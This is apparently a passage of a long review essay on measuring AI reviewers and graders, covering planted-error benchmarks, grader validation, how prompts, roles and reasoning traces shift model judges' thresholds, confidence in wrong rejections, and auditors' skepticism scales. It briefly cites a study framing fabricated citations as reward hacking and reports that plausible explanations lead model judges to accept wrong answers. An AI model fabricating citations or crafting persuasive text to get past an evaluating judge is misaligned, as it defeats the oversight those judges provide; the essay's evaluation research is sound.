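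People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In FLAWS, two annotators disagreed in 11% of cases about whether a model had located a planted error. The automatic grader differed from their shared judgment in only 7 of the 253 cases where they agreed, but this understates its error rate because it leaves out the cases that people found hard.

A model grader might also favour reviewers from its own company. Zubeldia and colleagues compared each grader's votes with those of the other two and found no sign of this. But most code-review benchmarks with model graders don't even report how well the grader agrees with people, according to *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026).

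### Testing a grader with known complaints

High agreement with people can mean very little if nearly every item has the same right answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a model grader to decide whether citations were real. The grading pipeline agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but a grader that called every citation real could have done as well on that sample. In a second check, the pipeline caught 57 of 73 citations (78%) that people had labelled as fabricated.

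A grader therefore needs the same kind of test as a reviewer. The test must include enough false complaints and enough true ones to score each group separately.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran such a test in a study of code reviewers. The grader was a local model that read the code and, without an answer key, judged each complaint real, not real or unverifiable. Kwon first mixed 206 fabricated complaints in with the reviewers' own, and the grader rejected all 206. But these were easy to reject, since a complaint about a variable that doesn't exist is obviously false.

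For a harder test, Kwon took complaints that seemed to be real and changed a detail, such as the location of the fault, a number, or what the code does. The grader rejected all 12 altered complaints. It kept 11 of 12 unaltered ones and abstained on the other. Kwon had predicted that it would catch only 40–75% of the altered ones. (The labels in a first version gave away which complaints were altered, so Kwon rebuilt the test before scoring it.)

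This is good evidence that the grader doesn't approve everything, but it is weaker than it first appears. Six of the altered complaints stated that the code was correct, so the grader could have rejected them for not being complaints. That leaves six informative cases, and Kwon calculates that even with no misses in those six, the true miss rate could be as high as about 50%.

Kwon drew the unaltered complaints from those that the same grader had already judged real, so if the grader keeps them, that shows only that it is consistent, not that it is right. A better test would use complaints verified independently, for example by running the program on an input that makes it fail, and would have someone else write the false ones.

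Kwon decided separately, using a keyword rule, whether a complaint named the planted defect. To check that the keywords had not been fitted to the results, Kwon derived them again by comparing the flawed files with their clean versions. None of the 72 verdicts changed, although one of the eight files had no clean version.

### Eight cases with three repetitions each

Kwon's main comparison shows how easily a small benchmark can produce a false discovery. One setup reviewed each program in a single pass. The other added a second pass, in which each model revised its own list of complaints. Both setups ran three times on each of eight programs, and each program had a planted defect. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, that found the defect.

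| Program | One pass | Two passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| **Total** | **14 of 24** | **22 of 24** | **+8** |

If we treat the 24 runs of each setup as independent, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.017, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. This is the probability of a gap at least this large if the setups are equally good.

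But runs on the same program tend to agree, so they are not independent. If every one-pass run had the same 58% chance of success, about two of the eight programs would give the same result all three times, but five did.

Kwon therefore repeated the test with the program as the unit. If the setups are equally good, each program's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Three of the differences are zero, so the other five can have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. Only two of these, all plus and all minus, give a total as far from zero as 8. The p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is no longer significant. Without program 8, the one with no clean version, it would be 2/16 = 0.125.

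More repetitions would not have helped much. They give a better estimate of how often a setup finds these eight defects, but they don't show how it does on a ninth. A standard formula makes this concrete. With *k* programs, *m* runs on each and a correlation ρ between runs on the same program, the runs are worth

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the one-pass setup, ρ is about 0.53 (a rough estimate, since it comes from only eight programs), so its 24 runs are worth about 12. Ten runs on each program would be worth about 14, and no number of repetitions could bring the total above about 15.

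More programs would give the study more statistical power. Kwon calculates that 12 programs would give an 80% chance of a significant result if the second pass improves detection on 60% of programs and never makes it worse. If it improves detection on 40%, the study would need 19.

Repeated runs help measure how much a reviewer varies, and here they further weaken the result. In the two-pass setup, 20 of the 22 detections came from the first pass, which used the same prompts as the one-pass setup. The second pass therefore added only two of the eight extra detections. Another two-pass setup, with the same first-pass prompts, had 15 detections after its first pass.

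Kwon also made four comparisons between setups, which increases the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. Correcting for this alone raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.068.

Larger studies can avoid the clustering problem in their analysis. Song averaged the runs on each of 30 items before testing. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers, which keeps the errors in each paper together.

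### What zero false alarms can show

In the backtest benchmark, one reviewer rejected none of the 48 correct code items, but its underlying false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. The simplest textbook confidence interval doesn't show this uncertainty, because it calculates the margin of error from the observed rate and gives 0% to 0%.

The Wilson interval calculates the margin from each possible true rate instead. A rate *F* belongs in the 95% interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With *n* items and no false alarms, the condition is

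*F* ≤ 1.96 √(*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*),

which simplifies to *F* ≤ 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). For 48 items, the upper limit is 7.4%.

If 5% of items are flawed, a false-alarm rate of 7.4% would make 58% of rejections mistaken even if the reviewer caught every flaw. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to 1%, the reviewer would have to be tested on about 380 correct items and accept them all.

Even the upper limit of 7.4% is correct only if the 48 items are independent, but they are variations on a fixed set of templates, six for each of eight flaws. If the six items for each flaw always got the same verdict, there would in effect be only eight independent items, and the upper limit would be 32%. The correct limit is presumably between the two.

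### Precision gained by discarding complaints

Many review systems filter their complaints before anyone sees them. This can raise precision (the share of reported complaints that are right) without making the reviewer better at finding flaws.

Suppose a reviewer raises 100 complaints, of which 60 are real. One filter keeps 45 real complaints and 5 false ones. Another keeps 54 real and 6 false. Both filters have 90% precision, but the first discards 15 real complaints and the second only 6. Precision doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated only from the complaints each filter keeps.

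Kwon quotes a warning from a production code-review tool's filter instructions: removing a correct comment "silently destroys a real finding". Yet the filter keeps no list or count of the comments it deletes.

The hit rate shows part of the loss. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. Those figures don't show whether it detected the other bugs and then discarded them, or never detected them. An evaluator needs the hit rate both before and after filtering to tell which happened. Kwon reports both rates for three setups. In each, the filter removed two to four complaints without losing any planted defect.

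This still leaves real flaws that are not in the answer key. The evaluator should also report how many complaints the filter discarded and why, and have someone check a random sample of the discarded complaints. Kwon's system doesn't mark a run as complete until it has audited those complaints.

Complaints that the grader couldn't verify should be counted separately. For an outside tool in Kwon's study, the grader judged 1 of 94 complaints false and couldn't verify 7 others. The share of false complaints could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%, even if all the grader's other verdicts were right.

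Failed runs can distort the results too. A reviewer that crashes leaves an empty list of complaints, which looks like a correct acceptance if the paper is a correct control. One of Kwon's scripts recorded 24 of 24 paired runs as complete when only two had output from all the planned reviewers. In Song's study, 14 of the 900 reviews failed. When Song left them out, GPT-5.4 scored better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with p = 0.020, but counting them as reviews that found nothing raised p to 0.071.

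## How instructions and accompanying explanations change a reviewer's threshold and confidence

A benchmark score describes a reviewer under one prompt, even when the answer key is sound and the grader is reliable. Small changes to the prompt can shift the reviewer's threshold substantially. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, changing the order of the answer options shifted the threshold (*c*) by 0.78 on average and sensitivity (d′) by only 0.16. The order carries no information about the text, so ideally neither would have changed.

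### Better detection or readier rejection

An instruction can raise a reviewer's hit rate by lowering its threshold, without making it better at telling errors from correct text. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models looked for 145 known errors in manuscripts. A prompt that stressed verification raised the share they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. A lower threshold alone could explain this rise. If the false-alarm rate had also gone from 5% to 11%, for example, d′ would have barely changed.

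Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, report both rates for three prompts. A model judge reviews chains of reasoning, each of which makes a step-by-step moral judgement about a social situation shown as an image with a short text. Some chains are clean. In others, the researchers removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. The generic prompt asks only whether the reasoning contains a factual or logical error. The second prompt defines the three types of error, and the third also tells the judge to check for a missing premise. The table gives the results for removed steps, with d′ and *c* calculated from the two rates.

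| Prompt | Omissions caught | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Error types defined | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Defining the error types let the judge catch more than twice as many omissions without rejecting any more clean chains. The fall in *c* between the first two rows doesn't mean the judge's threshold for rejecting dropped, because *c* also falls when flaws become easier to see, as the section on scoring explained.

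The third prompt made the judge much more likely to reject chains, but the judge caught fewer omissions than it would have if only its threshold had changed. It rejected half of the clean chains and caught 90% of the omissions. With the sensitivity it had under the second prompt, it would have caught 95% while rejecting the same share of clean chains. The third prompt also reduced the detection of contradictions from 98% to 82%, and of invented details from 99% to 80%. Park and colleagues suspect that the judge over-applied the category it had been told to look for.

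Some of those false alarms may be defensible, since almost any argument skips a step that somebody could call necessary. The two annotators who checked the clean chains had few disagreements, mostly about possible omissions.

A list of error types only helps with errors that somebody thought to list. Asking the generic question repeatedly is a poor substitute. When Park and colleagues asked it five times about each of 50 chains with a missing step, 58% of the omissions went unnoticed all five times.

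### Assigned roles and requested outputs

A more general way to ask for doubt is to give the reviewer a skeptical role. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on its 48 flawed and 48 correct strategies, presented as code. The prompt said that clean strategies are common, and only the assigned role changed.

| Role | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Mean stated confidence |
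|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 100% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Quantitative reviewer | 100% | 2.1% | 95.2% |
| Skeptical reviewer | 100% | 10.4% | 92.8% |
| Risk manager | 95.8% | 12.5% | 91.1% |

The "skeptical reviewer" rejected five correct strategies that the auditor had accepted. It could not catch any additional flaws, because the auditor had already found all 48. With subtler flaws, the same role might have caught some that the auditor missed.

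In the "risk manager" role, the model rejected six correct strategies and missed two flawed ones. A lower threshold for rejection can't explain the misses, so the role seems to have made the model both stricter and worse at telling correct strategies from flawed ones.

These are small numbers. The sign-flipping test that Kwon used for code reviewers gives p = 0.06 for the skeptical reviewer against the auditor and p = 0.03 for the risk manager. Both calculations assume the templated strategies are independent.

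The output that a prompt asks for can also change the threshold. When Jin and Chen asked code reviewers to add an explanation and a fix to their verdict, false alarms rose and the share of buggy programs accepted fell from an average of 11.5% to 7.9%. The average rates give a *c* of −0.50 and a d′ of 1.4 with the short prompt, and a *c* of −0.84 and a d′ of 1.1 with the long one. The longer prompt therefore made reviewers stricter and, if anything, slightly worse at telling buggy programs from correct ones.

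In the later replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the long prompt raised some models' false-alarm rates more than others. GPT-6 Luna's rate rose by 2.6 percentage points. Among the Claude and Qwen models, the increase was smaller for the stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 1.9 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 7.8, while Qwen 3.7 Plus rose by 2.1 and Qwen 3.8 Flash by 8.3.

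The replication ran the examples in each program's written requirements and showed reviewers the results, but this lowered the average false-alarm rate by only 1.5 points, less than a third of what the long prompt had added. With the corrected labels, the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero.

The extra false alarms may still be acceptable, because the long prompt also produces explanations and fixes that a developer can use. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, according to model judges, and 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. The replication estimates that for 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the long prompt would cause two more false alarms and yield about nine working fixes. The long prompt therefore looks worthwhile if a developer reads the reviews, but not if a program uses only the verdict.

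The same instructions can have opposite effects on two reviewers. Zubeldia and colleagues gave longer, structured instructions to reviewers of astrophysics papers. Among objections to clean papers, the share that were clearly false fell from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude.

### Accounts of supposed checks

A reviewer often receives both the work and the author's account of how it was done, which Chen and colleagues call a procedural trace. The trace could make the reviewer complacent, because it suggests that somebody has already checked the work, or more suspicious, because it contains more claims to verify. Their restaurant experiment, used as an example in the section on scoring, tested which of these happens.

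In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that suits a budget and has good food and service. The reviewer sees four candidates with their price levels, seven excerpts from real customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation. The correct version recommends Le Sel, which meets all the criteria. The flawed version recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive. In one of the excerpts, a customer complains about an $80 meal for two. The prompt includes a warning that the assistant is sometimes wrong and an instruction to check its claims against the evidence.

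Each recommendation came with one of four levels of trace:

- **None:** the recommendation alone.
- **Concise:** a four-step summary of how the assistant chose.
- **Detailed:** a walk through the criteria that declares each one satisfied.
- **Fullest:** the detailed trace plus a claim to have re-examined one particular criterion, the one that the flawed recommendation violates. The claim is false for the flawed version and true for the correct one.

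The reviewer saw each excerpt with a label naming the restaurant it described in half of the trials, and without the name in the other half. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,560 judgments, 4,551 of them usable.

Reviewers who saw a trace still rejected recommendations with errors they could see. The hit rate was 99.3% without a trace and 100% with either of the two longest traces. In 98% of the hits, the reviewer also named the violated criterion, so these weren't lucky rejections.

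False alarms rose steeply, however. The pooled figures for all five reviewers, without labels on the evidence, are:

| Trace | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Fullest | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The traces probably lowered the reviewers' threshold, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but their claim that sensitivity did not change depends on very few misses. Without a trace, the reviewers missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations, and with a detailed trace they missed none. If they had missed four in both cases, d′ would have fallen from 2.42 to 1.90, and *c* would have moved only to −1.20. With hit rates this close to 100%, it is hard to tell how much of the increase in false alarms came from a lower threshold and how much from reviewers being less able to distinguish correct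 work from flawed work.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the claims of verification caused the shift, not the trace's length, since the fullest trace is the longest but produced no more false alarms than the detailed one. This isn't very convincing, because the detailed trace added most of the extra length and most of the extra claims at once. The reviewer that reacted most strongly was also already rejecting 98% of correct recommendations with the detailed trace, so its false alarms had little room to rise. A long trace without any claims of checking would have been a better test.

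#### Labels on the evidence

Labelling the excerpts greatly reduced false alarms, but they still rose as the trace became fuller. The table compares no trace with the fullest trace for the three models that reacted most.

| Reviewer | No labels, no trace | No labels, fullest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, fullest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
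| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The reviewers' stated reasons partly explain the improvement. In about 60% of the 592 false alarms raised without labels, the reviewer objected that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With labels, no reviewer raised this objection.

But the total number of false alarms fell by only 250, to 342, although the objection had accounted for about 355 of them. Rejections because no excerpt positively confirmed some criterion rose from roughly 60 to 170. The models seem to have rejected some of the same recommendations for a different stated reason, so their stated reasons may overstate how much of the problem came from the missing labels. The fall in the false-alarm rate is a safer measure, and it is large enough to make labelling worthwhile.

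In nearly half of the remaining false alarms, the reviewer cited real negative evidence about the recommended restaurant. Chen and colleagues count these as mistakes because the restaurant met every criterion by their standard. But whether a restaurant has good food is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these objections may have been reasonable.

#### The two models that barely moved

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reacted much less. Without labels, Opus 4.6's false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7's from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates are uncertain enough that their true trends could be as steep as Gemma's estimated trend. With labels, the contrast is clearer, because Gemma's false alarms still rose sharply while Opus 4.7's showed no trend.

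Both Opus models come from Anthropic and differ from the other three in size, training and release policy, so the experiment can't show what made them steadier. It does show that a company could avoid much of the problem by testing several reviewers on its own traces and choosing a steady one.

#### Errors in plain view

The main limitation of the experiment is that the evidence of every error was on the screen. A reviewer only had to find the bad review and match it to the recommendation. The near-perfect hit rates are therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers catch hidden flaws, such as a test the author never ran or a result the author left out. A confident account of the work might well distract a reviewer from such a flaw. Chen and colleagues name buried errors as the natural next test.

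### Explanations that win acceptance

An explanation can make reviewers more lenient when the evidence is harder to read. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans. Each answer appeared both alone and with a plausible explanation supporting it.

A plain explanation reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7% and of right answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, the threshold *c* rose by about 0.4, with no clear change in sensitivity, d′. (Cai and colleagues report the shift as −0.4 because they define *c* without the minus sign.) None of these rejection rates is close to 0% or 100%, so threshold and sensitivity can be separated more reliably here than in the restaurant experiment. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

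Cai and colleagues also tested explanations that did not support the answer, a control the restaurant experiment lacked. Generic text in the form of an explanation made the models very slightly more likely to reject (a shift of 0.08 in *c*), and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them far more likely to reject (a shift of 0.95). So leniency came from text that supported the particular answer, not from the mere presence of an explanation. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques made the models about as lenient as a plain justification did.

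Explanations made reviewers more lenient here but more suspicious in the restaurant experiment. This may be because the explanations of images gave reasons to believe the answer, while the restaurant traces contained only claims that the assistant had checked things. The restaurant reviewers were also warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Neither experiment varied these factors, so this is a guess.

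Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that the reviewer matters as well. They gave 500 factual questions to a small model, Qwen3-8B, which answered only 23.2% correctly. Qwen3-8B and other models then judged the answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The table converts three of the results into the measures used above, with the figure for the answer alone before each arrow.

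| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | 0.62 → −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | 0.37 → −0.64 |

The reasoning made the weak reviewer more lenient and the two strong ones stricter. Neither strong reviewer's d′ improved, although Tu, Ni and Bi suggest that strong reviewers can use the reasoning to spot errors. Claude's accuracy did rise from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a reviewer could gain accuracy just by rejecting more of them. On a set with mostly right answers, the same change in Claude's behaviour would have lowered its accuracy.

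When the reasoning came from a better author, DeepSeek-V3.1, every reviewer, even the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers than it did without any reasoning. Polished reasoning seems to make strong reviewers more lenient too, while clumsy reasoning seems to make them stricter. This fits the results of a separate test, in which adding true but irrelevant facts to the reasoning made nearly all the reviewers more likely to reject the answer.

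Wording affects people too. Park and colleagues showed 800 participants one reasoning chain each and asked whether it contained an error. Of those who read a hedged version, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 40.5% of those who read a version full of words like "clearly" and "definitely". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors. However, these percentages appear to include people who read chains without errors, because the average for flawed chains alone was about 58%. The confident tone may have made readers less willing to report any error without making them worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones.

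### Confidence in wrong rejections

A misplaced threshold would do less harm if a reviewer showed doubt about its wrong rejections, because a person could then check the rejections it doubted. In the restaurant experiment, each reviewer rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Reviewer | Correct acceptances | Wrong rejections | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.3 | 75.6 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.8 | 66.1 | 13.7 |
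| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.9 | 94.4 | 0.5 |

MiniMax M2.5 was in between, with a drop of 6.6 points. Qwen had the most false alarms, and its confidence was almost no help in spotting them. With the fullest trace and no labels, it rejected nearly everything, so only about half of its rejections were right on a set that was half flawed. Its average confidence in the wrong rejections was still 94.

This comparison doesn't establish that Gemma's drop in confidence is more useful, although it looks that way. A user who receives a rejection needs to know whether it is right, but the comparison is between wrong rejections and correct acceptances. Gemma may simply be less confident whenever it rejects something. If its correct rejections also averaged about 76, its confidence wouldn't help the user find the wrong ones. The conclusion about Qwen is safer because the scale ends at 100, so its correct rejections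 could average at most 5.6 points higher than its wrong ones.

Reviewers in the backtest study also stated their confidence, and they made errors even when it was high. In the 281 audits with stated confidence above 85%, confidence averaged 94%, but reviewers wrongly rejected 35% of the correct strategies. That error rate can't be compared directly with the 94% because it excludes verdicts on flawed strategies. If half of the 281 audits were of correct strategies and every verdict on a flawed one was right, about 82% of all these verdicts would be right, still well below 94%.

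In the role test, the skeptical reviewer and the risk manager raised the most false alarms and reported the lowest average confidence. On these figures, a confidence filter would tend to remove their rejections first, which is what a user would want. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* instead describes the pattern as the wrong direction and warns that a filter would discard the better roles' rejections first. The differences in confidence are only two to four points, though, and role averages don't show whether confidence separates right from wrong rejections within a role.

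An explanation can also overturn a model's confident judgment. Cai and colleagues looked at wrong answers that a model had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw them alone. The same model accepted 36–39% of them when they came with a plausible explanation and 10% when they came with generic filler text, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of the reversals.

Asking a reviewer the same question twice may give a better warning of error than asking for a confidence score. In the code-review replication, some requests ran twice by accident, and the verdict changed in 2.6% of 3,341 cases. Among 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, it changed in 28, or 17%. A changed verdict is therefore a good reason to look again, but the other 139 rejections did not change. Some of those will have been right, since some programs labelled correct turned out to be defective.

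## What auditing's skepticism scales measure and predict

Prompts and accompanying text can move a model's threshold so far that the model may not have any stable tendency to doubt. Auditing researchers have studied for decades whether people have one. An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors and lenders, mostly using records and explanations the company supplies, so the job is fairly close to a model reviewer's. Researchers have measured auditors' tendency to doubt with questionnaires and tested whether the scores predict what auditors do.

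### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

The international auditing standards define professional skepticism as an attitude that combines "a questioning mind" with a readiness to assess evidence critically, as Quadackers (2009) notes in *A study of auditors' skeptical characteristics and their relationship to skeptical judgments*. Regulators often blame failed audits on a lack of it. Quadackers cites one analysis that found too little skepticism in 60% of the enforcement cases it examined, all brought by the US securities regulator. But these were all failed audits, and nobody counted how often auditors were just as trusting in audits that turned out fine. Once an audit is known to have failed, any question the auditor didn't ask looks like a lack of skepticism.

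The definition doesn't specify what an auditor should assume at the start. It can be read as requiring either neutrality or presumptive doubt. A neutral auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and waits for evidence. An auditor with presumptive doubt assumes that a claim may well be wrong until the evidence supports it. Suppose a manager blames a delayed shipment for a jump in unsold stock. The neutral auditor asks for the shipping records without assuming the explanation is true or false. The auditor with presumptive doubt treats it as probably false and wants better records before accepting it.

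The profession officially favours neutrality. Some researchers prefer presumptive doubt, including Robinson (2011) in a study of auditors, *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Goal Framing and Time Pressure*. The arithmetic in the section on scoring shows that the better starting point depends on how often managers' claims are false and how much harm a missed falsehood does. Neither position takes these factors into account.

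### The two questionnaires

In the most widely used questionnaire, which Kathy Hurtt published in 2010, people rate their agreement with each of 30 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The researcher reverses the ratings for the eight statements where agreement indicates less skepticism, then adds up all 30 ratings to get a score from 30 to 180.

The statements cover six dimensions. Three concern evidence: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, and the search for knowledge. A fourth, interpersonal understanding, concerns why people behave as they do. The last two, autonomy and self-esteem, are included because an auditor who notices a problem must also be willing to act on it.

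The statements are deliberately general, such as "I think that learning is exciting" and "I take my time when making decisions". A person could agree strongly with both and still believe whatever a client says. This is less of a flaw if skepticism means neutrality, since a neutral auditor doesn't particularly expect the client to lie.

The other questionnaire, Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, dates from 1967 and was not designed for auditors. It measures how reliable people think others are. Auditing researchers use it to measure presumptive doubt by inverting the scores, so that a high score means low trust. The table uses figures that Khan and Oczkowski (2021) collected in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*.

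| | Hurtt's scale | Inverted Rotter scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of skepticism | neutrality | presumptive doubt |
| Statements | 30 | 25 |
| Possible scores | 30–180 | 25–125 |
| Average score across studies | 135 | 75 |
| Studies using it | 35 | 4 |
| Internal consistency (Cronbach's α) | 0.68–0.97 | 0.76–0.82 |

An average of 135 on Hurtt's scale is 4.5 per statement, so the typical respondent mildly agrees with most statements. Comparisons between groups give the scale mixed support. In one American study, certified fraud examiners averaged 145 and ordinary public accountants 137, which is the order a valid scale should produce. In another, graduate students averaged 146, undergraduates 140 and experienced auditors only 131. Either auditors lose skepticism on the job, or the scale partly measures enthusiasm for learning, which students have more of or are more eager to report.

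According to a research summary from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), auditors with more neutral skepticism feel better suited to their jobs and are less inclined to leave, while the opposite is true of auditors with more presumptive doubt. The two questionnaires therefore probably measure different traits, and a result for one shouldn't be taken as a result for the other.

### Why a consistent scale may not predict conduct

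Researchers often defend Hurtt's scale by citing its internal consistency, meaning how far people who score high on some statements also score high on the rest. The usual measure is Cronbach's α. For *k* statements with equal variances and an average correlation *r̄* between pairs, it is

α = *kr̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄*).

Across studies, α for Hurtt's scale averages about 0.85. Because the scale has 30 statements, an average correlation of only 0.16 between them is enough to produce that value. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high α even when its statements are only weakly related.

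The formula for α uses only people's answers to the scale, so a high α doesn't show that the scale predicts conduct. Thirty questions about how much people love cooking would probably have an excellent α, but the answers might still be a poor guide to who makes dinner, which depends on things like who gets home first and who is tired. Testing whether a scale predicts conduct requires measuring conduct separately and comparing the two. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016) point out in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* that Hurtt tested her scale for reliability but not for whether it predicts auditors' decisions.

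Random error in a scale weakens its correlations with other measures, which can't exceed the square root of the scale's reliability. For a reliability of 0.85 that limit is 0.92, so if Hurtt's scale turns out to be nearly unrelated to auditors' conduct, random error in the scale can't be the main reason.

### The 2021 meta-regression

Khan and Oczkowski pooled earlier results to try to settle whether skepticism questionnaires predict how people judge and act. They distinguish trait skepticism, a person's lasting tendency to question evidence, from state skepticism, which a person shows in a particular judgment (such as an estimate of fraud risk) or action (such as asking for more records). If the questionnaires work, people who score higher on trait skepticism should show more state skepticism.

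They found 32 studies that had tested this relationship. Only 15 reported the simple correlations needed for pooling, and after dropping one outlier they had 72 correlations from 14 studies. Of these, 55 were positive (24 statistically significant) and 17 were negative (one statistically significant).

The unweighted average correlation between trait scores and state skepticism was 0.139. Weighting by precision, which gives larger studies more influence, lowered it to 0.106. The weighted correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation in state skepticism. If both measures follow bell curves, an auditor in the upper half of trait scores has a 53% chance of being in the upper half for state skepticism, so an audit firm that hired by the questionnaire would do little better than choosing at random.

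Even this average may be too high, because journals prefer significant results. A study of 25 people needs a correlation of about 0.4 to reach significance, while a study of 400 needs only about 0.1. If insignificant results stay in the drawer, the small studies that do get published will tend to report large correlations. Khan and Oczkowski looked for this pattern by fitting

*r* = β₀ + β₁ × *SE* + error,

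where *r* is a study's correlation and *SE* is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. A positive β₁ means that less precise studies report larger correlations. β₀ is the correlation to expect from a study so large that its standard error is zero, and it serves as the corrected estimate.

β₁ came out at 1.14 and clearly above zero. β₀ was 0.03 and not significantly different from zero. A variant that uses the squared standard error gave 0.07, also not significant once the analysis allowed for correlations from the same study resembling each other. On this evidence, questionnaire scores have no demonstrable link to skeptical conduct.

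Khan and Oczkowski suggest that the pattern may come from study design rather than publication bias, because the smaller studies perhaps used designs that produce larger correlations. When they added features of each study's design to the equation, β₁ was no longer significant. But β₁ fell only from 1.14 to 0.93, while its margin of error roughly tripled, as tends to happen when an analyst adds seven variables to an equation with data from 14 studies. The result fits publication bias about as well as it fits differences in design. If design explains the whole pattern, the better average is the uncorrected 0.106, which is still small.

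According to the same analysis's abstract, correlations are lower with Rotter's scale and when the case involves little risk, and higher among students and new auditors. Only the effect of low risk remains significant under the strictest test used.

### Different outcomes under one name

The meta-regression's biggest weakness is what it counts as state skepticism. The outcomes in the original 15 studies include an auditor's estimate of the likelihood of fraud, which is clearly relevant. They also include the auditor's income, students' ethical views on earnings manipulation, how far accounting students had absorbed the profession's values, and whether auditors felt that their boss supported them. In several studies, skepticism is itself the outcome, and the researchers asked whether time pressure or the size of the audit fee affects it.

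The study of support from the boss had the largest influence on the pooled results, lowering correlations by about 0.16. As predicted, auditors with more presumptive doubt felt less supported. This is a reasonable finding about the workplace, but it has no bearing on whether a doubtful auditor is more likely to question a suspicious invoice.

Pooling like this can also push the average up. Ten of the 15 studies were surveys, although the paper describes its subject as the experimental literature. If people rate both their skepticism and the quality of their audits in the same survey, those who like to present themselves well will score high on both.

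So the average of 0.106 combines results on several questions, and it is hard to know whether combining them raised or lowered it. It shows that researchers have not established a general link, but it is much weaker evidence that trait skepticism is unrelated to a specific task such as finding a contradiction in a set of records. Evidence on that has to come from studies that gave auditors such a task.

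### Evidence in favour of the trait

The closest human equivalent of a planted-error benchmark is an experiment that Hurtt, Martha Eining and David Plumlee described in a 2008 working paper. They planted inconsistencies in an audit file (a team's record of its checks and conclusions) and asked auditors to review it. Khan and Oczkowski report that the study included 83 American practitioners, who averaged 139 on Hurtt's scale. According to Koch and colleagues, auditors with higher scores found more of the inconsistencies and thought of more explanations for possible errors, especially when something in the case had already made them wary. IFAC describes the same pattern in a 2015 paper by Hurtt and colleagues, apparently a later version, in which the files concerned a company's debt and inventory.

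This study is better evidence than most of what went into the meta-regression, which did not include it. The auditors did a realistic task, and the researchers knew where the inconsistencies were. But a count of contradictions found, like a hit rate, does not account for false alarms, and the high scorers might also have objected to more entries that were sound. They might also have been more able or more diligent, which the questionnaire could pick up through its statements about learning and taking time.

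Koch and colleagues chose an outcome that is harder to explain by a general readiness to object. They gave 253 experienced auditors at a large firm in Germany a mixture of good and bad news about a company, in different orders, and asked how likely the company was to survive. The order shouldn't matter, but people usually give too much weight to whatever they heard last (recency bias). An auditor who doubted everything would rate survival as less likely whatever the order, whereas one who weighed the evidence evenly would be less affected by the order.

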